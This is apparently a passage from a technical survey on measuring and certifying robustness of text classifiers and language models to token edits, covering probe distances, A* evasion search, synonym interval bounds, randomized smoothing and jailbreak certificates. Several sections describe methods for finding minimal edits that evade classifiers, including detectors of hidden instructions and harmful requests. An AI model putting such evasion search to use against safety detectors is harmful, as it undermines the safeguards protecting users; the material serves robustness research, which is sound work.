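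The condition is very hard to meet, because covering a ball of radius $19\delta$ with balls of radius $\delta$ takes at least $19^q$ balls in $q$ dimensions. That is 361 balls in two dimensions and about $10^{41}$ in 32 dimensions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari used 32 directions for their main results with blended tokens, but their generator produced a median of 35 usable paraphrases per sentence.

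Candidates spaced closely along the single worst direction would be enough, even if they did not cover the rest of the ball, and the number needed does not grow with the dimension. The paraphrases of FinBERT's sentences were far too sparse even for this. Along that direction, the largest gap between usable candidates was typically at least 83% of the allowed distance.

### Distances in activation space

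Even when the input is text, the distance from a layer's activations to a linear probe's decision boundary can be computed exactly. The probe classifies the activations $h$ by the sign of $w\cdot h+b$. Because this expression is linear in $h$, the $\ell_2$ distance from $h$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot h+b|/\|w\|_2$.

The probe's raw score has to be rescaled to give this distance. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on every layer of nine language models to recognize harmful prompts, after standardizing the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing the score by $\|w\|_2$ therefore gives a distance in standardized units. Getting the distance in the original activations requires dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation before taking the norm. Without this step, scores from two layers are not comparable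 as distances.

The usefulness of an exact distance also depends on how well the boundary separates the classes. Sim and Park found that the fitted linear boundaries sharply separated harmful from harmless prompts on the data mixture used to fit them. On the hardest held-out benchmarks, boundaries based on the average activation of each class separated the two groups more reliably.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, use the exact distance to analyse a detector of instructions hidden in documents. The detector raises an alarm when the probes at enough layers fire. Suppose two layers must fire, and a harmless document is at distances 0.5, 2 and 3 from the boundaries at three layers. Then changes smaller than 2 at every layer cannot cause a false alarm. Chen and colleagues call this radius exact, but it is only a lower bound if the same vector has to cross several boundaries,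 because crossing two perpendicular boundaries at distance 1 takes a vector of length $\sqrt2$.

The guarantee covers false alarms on harmless documents, not hidden instructions that the detector misses. It also assumes an adversary who adds vectors directly to the activations, while the attackers the detector is meant to stop can only write text.

Like any hidden margin, the distance can therefore understate robustness, because no text may produce the activations at the nearest boundary point, or overstate it, because a tiny edit may move the activations far past the boundary. Ebrahimi and colleagues show examples from their character-level classifier in which one edit moved a word's internal vector so far that the original word was no longer among its five nearest neighbours. When "past" was changed to "pas!t", for example, the nearest neighbour was "pasturing".

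Controlling activations also gives an attacker much more power than controlling tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) estimated how many output tokens an attacker can dictate for each input token they control. The number was far less than one for attackers who changed the tokens, even though the search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, but not for attackers who changed the activations directly.

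To draw conclusions about text edits from a distance in activation space, we need a limit on how far an edit can move the activations. For example, if no permitted edit moves $h$ by more than 1.5, and $h$ is at distance 2 from the probe's boundary, then no permitted edit changes the probe's decision.

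## Measuring and certifying robustness in token edits

The distance from a text to the decision boundary can be measured as the smallest number of token edits that changes the classifier's decision. This count does not depend on how far each edit moves the embeddings or activations. As before, an adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance and a certificate gives a lower bound.

### Substitutions, edits and units

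The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It counts only substitutions. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Turning "cat" into "chat" takes one insertion. In HotFlip, the same change takes three substitutions because the character slots are fixed.

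*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines edit distance recursively. If two texts start with the same token, their distance is the distance between what remains after removing that token from both. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the smallest distance that remains after deleting, inserting or substituting one token at the start. If one text is empty, the distance is the number of tokens in the other.

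Both distances depend on the unit being edited. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count characters, while *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts words separated by spaces. Changing "good" to "terrible" takes one word edit or eight character edits. Deleting the space in "good film" is one character edit but two word edits, because one word disappears and the other changes. Any one-character edit takes at most two word edits, so a certificate for two word edits also covers every one-character edit. The unit describes what the adversary may do and need not match the model's tokens.

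Neither distance measures meaning. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse a review's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. A large radius is therefore not always desirable. Huang and colleagues point out that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas fake-news detection usually depends on more of the text. Both distances also ignore grammar, so a certificate has to cover many nonsensical texts that no attacker would use.

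### Why checking every edit fails

A text of $n$ words, with a vocabulary of $V$ words, has

$$\binom{n}{k}(V-1)^k$$

neighbours that differ from it in exactly $k$ positions. News items in AG-News, a standard collection sorted into four topics, average about 38 words. With a vocabulary of 50,265, which Huang and colleagues use, and a classifier that processes 10,000 texts per second, the count grows like this:

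| Substitutions | Texts to check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 million years |

Allowing insertions adds another two million texts at distance 1. There are far fewer possible characters than tokens, and in tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an AG-News text had at most 85,686 neighbours at distance 1 under character edits. Checking them all took 15 to 29 seconds per text for a small network, but checking all texts at distance 2 was infeasible.

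Limiting substitutions to synonyms makes exhaustive checking feasible only when few words are replaced. If 20 words in a text have ten synonyms each, there are 200 texts with one substitution, 19,000 with two and 1.1 million with three, but 1.6 billion with five. *TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) checks all texts with one substitution, then all texts with two, and so on. The lower bound on the distance rises each time no text at a level changes the prediction, while a separate search for adversarial texts lowers the upper bound. Both bounds are valid even if the program is stopped early. If they meet, they give the exact distance, but only for replacements with listed synonyms in the words that the program considers eligible.

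### How many single words flip a decision

Checking every possible single-word substitution is feasible but slow. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, used this exhaustive check to define two measures. The flip capability $\kappa(w)$ of a word $w$ is the share of correctly classified sentences whose predicted label can be changed by replacing one word with $w$. The robustness measure $\rho$ is the share of all pairs of such a sentence and a vocabulary word in which the word cannot change the label at any position. It equals 1 minus the average of $\kappa$ over the vocabulary.

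They computed both exactly for classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model. This took 197 GPU hours for news topics and 115 for film reviews, and $\rho$ was 90.9% and 83.8%, respectively.

$\rho$ can be high even if almost every sentence has a boundary distance of 1, because a single word that flips the decision is enough to put a sentence at that distance. A $\rho$ of 90.9%, for example, means that on average about 2,700 of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary can flip a given news sentence. $\rho$ also counts flips caused by edits that change the meaning. Swapping "good" for "bad" in a review should change the decision, but a sentiment classifier with a $\rho$ of 100% would never change its decision after a one-word swap.

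Some words can flip far more classifications than others. Among the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, a single word could flip the classification of as many as 38.7% of the news sentences or 49.4% of the reviews. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, reports that these words account for almost half of all reversals, but the 49.4% is a share of sentences, not of reversals.

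To avoid the exhaustive check, Xu and colleagues rank substitutions by a first-order estimate and test the most promising ones until a set number in a row have failed to flip the prediction. They take the gradient after replacing the target word with a mask token, which worked better than using the original sentence. The search gives an upper bound on $\rho$ because it can miss substitutions that flip the prediction, but every flip it finds is real. For BERT the bounds were 91.5% and 86.4%, close to the exact values.

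Training on substitutions chosen by gradient raised the bound for film reviews from 86.4% to 99.8% on training sentences, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences.

### Searching a graph of edits

Beyond one or two edits, a search for the exact distance has to skip most combinations of edits and still guarantee that it finds the minimum. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, treat the possible inputs as a graph. Each node is an input that could really occur, and each edge is an edit the adversary can make, with an assigned cost. The boundary distance is the cost of the lowest-cost path from the original input to one on the other side of the boundary.

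A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, estimates the remaining distance from each node to the decision boundary. It adds this estimate to the length of the path taken to the node so far, and always continues from the node with the lowest total among those it has reached. It stops when that node is across the boundary.

If the guide never overestimates the remaining distance, the evasion A* returns is provably the closest one. Suppose A* is about to stop at an evasion at distance 8 although one exists at distance 7. Some node on the path to the closer evasion must still be on the list of nodes to expand. That node's distance from the start plus its guide value is at most 7, so A* would have expanded it first.

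A certified lower bound on the continuous distance can serve as the guide. If each edit's weight is at least the distance it moves the input, then any sequence of edits that reaches the boundary has a total weight of at least the straight-line distance to it.

In the earlier example, the linear score $3x_1+4x_2-10$ is 25 at (5, 5), and the continuous $\ell_1$ distance to the decision boundary is 6.25. If each edit raises or lowers one coordinate by 1, six edits lower the score by at most 24, so the shortest evasion takes seven. An unguided search has to check all 85 points within six edits of the start. A* guided by the continuous distance can stop after 18, because it never continues from points where the number of edits so far plus the remaining continuous distance exceeds 7.

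For a linear model, the first-order estimate is the exact distance, so it can safely guide A* search. For a nonlinear model, it can overestimate the distance, and A* may then stop at an evasion that is not the nearest.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts that was right 88% of the time. Each account had 12 features, such as its age and number of replies, and they divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges. An edit moved one feature to the next range up or down, or changed whether the account used a particular app. For the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots, evading detection took a minimum of 2.2 edits on average, and making the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human took 3.9.

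The smallest evasion in $\ell_1$ distance was up to 26 times the continuous distance when the adversary only had to flip the decision, and up to 486 times when the detector had to be 75% confident. The continuous distance was a valid but very pessimistic measure of robustness because it allows changes that no account could make, such as moving a fraction of the way between ranges.

A* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than an unguided search. Multiplying the guide by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster. With this change, the theory guarantees only that an evasion costs at most five times the minimum, but every evasion found had the minimum cost. The first-order estimate, used as a guide on a nonlinear classifier, also led only to minimum-cost evasions, as the unguided search confirmed, but this result comes from one small dataset and is not a guarantee.

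A guide helps only if its values are large compared with the cost of an edit. With costs measured in $\ell_\infty$, each edit cost 1 but the average continuous distance was 0.059, and the search took as long as it did without a guide. The problem is worse for text, because the distance that a certificate guarantees in embedding space is often shorter than the step to the nearest other token. The guide then shows only that at least one more edit is needed, and A* still has to search among millions of neighbours.

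### Interval bounds over synonyms

Certificates do not require listing every edited text. The earliest certificates for text, from 2019, apply bound propagation to lists of allowed synonyms. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, the method records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, which gives the smallest box that contains them all. It then propagates these ranges through the network as it would for an image.

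Suppose the score is $e_1+2e_2-0.5$, and "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "fine" (0.8, 0.4) and "great" (1.2, −0.3). The scores are 0.5, 1.1 and 0.1, so no synonym flips the decision. But the box also contains the corner (0.8, −0.3), where the score is −0.3. No word has this embedding, but the bound covers the whole box, so the method returns "unknown".

One pass covers every combination of synonyms at every position. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, that is about $7\times10^{20}$ texts. Every word may change at once, but only to a word on its list, so the guarantee is not a radius measured in edits. It does not cover typos, inserted words or synonyms missing from the lists.

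The method needs the lists. Without them, any word may replace any other, so the box at each position contains the whole vocabulary and the bounds cover every text of the same length. The method also can't handle insertions or deletions, because the boxes require a fixed number of positions.

### Voting over texts with most words deleted

Randomized smoothing also works for text if random deletion replaces Gaussian noise. CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability $p$, classifies the remaining text, and repeats this thousands of times. As with images, the certificate applies to the majority vote and holds with a chosen probability, here 95%.

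Suppose an adversary substitutes $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining text is exactly what the same deletions would have left of the original. Only the other $1-p^r$ of the votes can change. In the worst case, the winner loses that share and the runner-up gains it, so the decision is safe as long as the winner's lead is greater than $2(1-p^r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius,

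$$r=\left\lfloor \log_p\!\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor,$$

where $\mu_1$ is a lower limit on the winner's share and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

The table gives the lead that the winner needs, in percentage points.

| Words deleted | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 6 edits | Largest possible radius |
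|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 72 | 98 | impossible | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 38 | 54 | 94 | 6 |
| 95% | 10 | 20 | 29 | 53 | 13 |

A higher deletion rate allows a larger radius but leaves less text for the classifier. At 95%, about 19 words of a 385-word article remain.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on texts with deleted words. They used 4,000 copies of each text to compute its radius.

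| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

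For spam and unreliable news, the median radius of 6 is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows, so the formula limits the result as much as the classifier does. Film reviews are about as long as the spam emails but have a much smaller radius, perhaps because a few words often express the verdict and deleting 90% of the review often removes them. Even the largest median in the table, 8 words out of 385, is about 2% of the text.

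An earlier method, RanMASK, replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them, so the text keeps its length, and its certificates cover only substitutions. Its median radius was the same as CERT-ED's on four of the five tasks and was 7 on SatNews. However, a ball in edit distance contains many more texts than a ball of the same radius in Hamming distance. At equal accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED's certificates covered up to $10^{10}$ times as many texts. CERT-ED was also about three times faster, though slightly less accurate on the short AG-News texts.

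### A Lipschitz constant in edits

LipsLev, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, needs a single pass and no random copies. If one edit changes the predicted class's lead $g$ over another class by at most $G$, the certified radius against that class is $g/G$, rounded down. For example, a lead of 2.4 with $G=1$ gives a radius of 2 edits.

$G$ is computed as the product of a constant for each layer, which requires a distance that also works inside the network. Edit distance compares sequences of characters, but the inner layers produce sequences of vectors. The ERP distance extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance, and substituting one vector for another adds the norm of their difference.

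For the embedding layer, the constant is the largest ERP distance that one edit can produce, which is the larger of the maximum norm of any character's embedding and the maximum distance between two embeddings. A convolutional layer processes short windows of characters, and its constant is the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window. An inserted character changes the few windows that contain it and shifts the later ones, but the shift adds nothing to the ERP distance. The network then sums its activations over all positions, so their order no longer matters, and the last constant is the dual norm of the difference between two classes' weights.

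Dividing each layer's output by that layer's constant during training keeps the total at 1 or less. The results below are for networks with one convolutional layer, and all distances are in characters. The exact figures come from checking every neighbour. The last two columns give lower and upper limits on robust accuracy at distance 2.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Robust at 1 edit, exact | Robust at 1 edit, certified | Robust at 2 edits, certified | Accuracy under attack at 2 edits |
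|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

On AG-News, the method certified 38.80% of texts at one edit and 13.93% at two, in texts of roughly 220 to 260 characters. These certificates are loose, since the exact figure at one edit is 23 percentage points higher. The certificates are nearly exact on the fake-news data, although the sample is only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, and changing one character in several hundred is also less likely to change a text's meaning. Each certificate took about a hundredth of a second on AG-News, compared with 29 seconds for the exact check.

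Networks with these certificates are less accurate. In a separate comparison on SST-2, the constrained networks reached only 63% to 67% accuracy, while ordinarily trained networks reached 86% to 89% but had no certificates. Always guessing the more common class would give 55.7%.

Smoothing does better on AG-News if the extra computation is acceptable. In the CERT-ED test, at least half the texts had a radius of two words, which covers every one-character edit. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 93.3%, so even if all its errors were among those texts, at least 43% of the test set was both correctly classified and certified against any one-character edit. However, CERT-ED needs thousands of passes through a much larger model, and its guarantee is probabilistic.

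According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, LipsLev is difficult to extend to current language models because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant and because changing one character can make the tokenizer split the surrounding text differently.

### Certificates for larger language models

Smoothing also works with large models that are available only through an interface. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) used it to certify that harmful requests stay recognizable as harmful. Their method replaces random tokens with others from the vocabulary, uses a language model to repair the text, and passes the result to a detector or chatbot.

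The certificate assumes the worst base model that still gives the correct answer on a known share of the noisy versions of the original request. This model is correct only on the versions that become rarest after the adversary's edits. Finding it is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited capacity with the most valuable items. Replacing tokens with random ones provably always gives certificates at least as good as replacing them with a mask.

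On a standard set of harmful requests, the certificates covered, on average, any change to 2.02 tokens or any added suffix of 6.41 tokens. One request shown in the paper is 11 words long, so two tokens are a larger share of it than of the news articles. However, an attacker who can append text can append more than six tokens.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports average radii for GPT-3.5, now an old model, of 1.58 substituted words on film-review sentences, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. The method first has a language model shorten each text to a fixed number of important words. It then makes copies with random words replaced by synonyms, discards those whose meaning seems to have changed, and takes a vote over the rest.

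These radii are not comparable with those of CERT-ED. They count changes to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the original, and one edit there might alter which words survive the shortening. The formula also contains a preset factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If each copy keeps $s$ of the $n$ words, the lead needed to certify $d$ substitutions is

$$2\gamma\left(1-\binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}\right).$$

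With $\gamma=1$, this is the usual masking certificate. If each copy keeps three of ten words, certifying one substitution requires a lead of 60 points, and certifying two would require 107, which is impossible. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 halves both figures, so two substitutions can be certified. Using the smaller value relies on the assumption that swapping in synonyms undoes part of the attack, and the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption.

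A simple check can expose a false certificate of this kind. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports average radii of more than 14 tokens for Llama-3-8B, with copies that keep 70% of the tokens. At that rate, any single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and a worst-case model could change its answer on all of them. The paper's proof therefore requires a lead of more than twice that share, or 140 percentage points, to certify even one edit, but a lead cannot exceed 100 points. The condition in the theorem is weaker than the one derived in the proof, and the reported radii do not follow from the proof.

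### Models that generate text

All these distances assume a short list of classes. A chatbot produces a sequence of tokens, and if each possible sequence is a class, the number of classes is enormous. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the count for a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, and gets a number with about 170,000 digits.

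They define the decision boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most probable outputs have equal probability. This applies the usual definition to whole outputs, but "Yes" and "Yes, it is" are different outputs, so a prompt can cross this boundary without any change in the meaning of the answer. Prompts are also discrete, so an exact tie between two outputs may never occur.

In place of the boundary they study the squared gap between the log-probabilities of the two likeliest outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

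$$\Phi(x)=\big(\log P(y_1\mid x)-\log P(y_2\mid x)\big)^2.$$

The decision potential surface consists of the values of $\Phi$ over all prompts, and it is zero exactly on the boundary. If the two most likely outputs have probabilities of 2% and 1%, the gap is $\log 2\approx0.69$ and $\Phi$ is about 0.48.

Nobody can list all the outputs to find the two most likely, so Liang and colleagues sample $K$ outputs and use the two most likely in the sample. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the true top two. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain an output with a probability of 1%. But in long answers, even the most likely wording can have a probability of one in a million, and a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it.

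With 10,000 samples, the error in $\Phi$ was below 64 for about 90% of prompts. An error of 64 is large near the boundary, where estimating 64 for a true value of 0 would make a tie look like a probability ratio of about 3,000 to one. The errors were measured against estimates from 20,000 samples, which can miss the same rare outputs.

Liang and colleagues also used harmful prompts to compare models before and after safety training. They found a flatter surface afterwards and took this as a sign that training had removed confident harmful answers. A small gap is weak evidence for that, because two wordings of the same refusal can also be almost equally likely. They suggest filtering out similar outputs where this matters.

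For an answer of one token, $\Phi$ is the square of the logit margin. It therefore measures how far the model scores one token above another at a given prompt, but not how many edits to the prompt would reverse their order. Measuring distance in edits requires first grouping the outputs into a few classes, such as refusing and complying. The model and the rule that sorts its outputs then form a classifier, so searches and smoothing apply to it as they do to any other.
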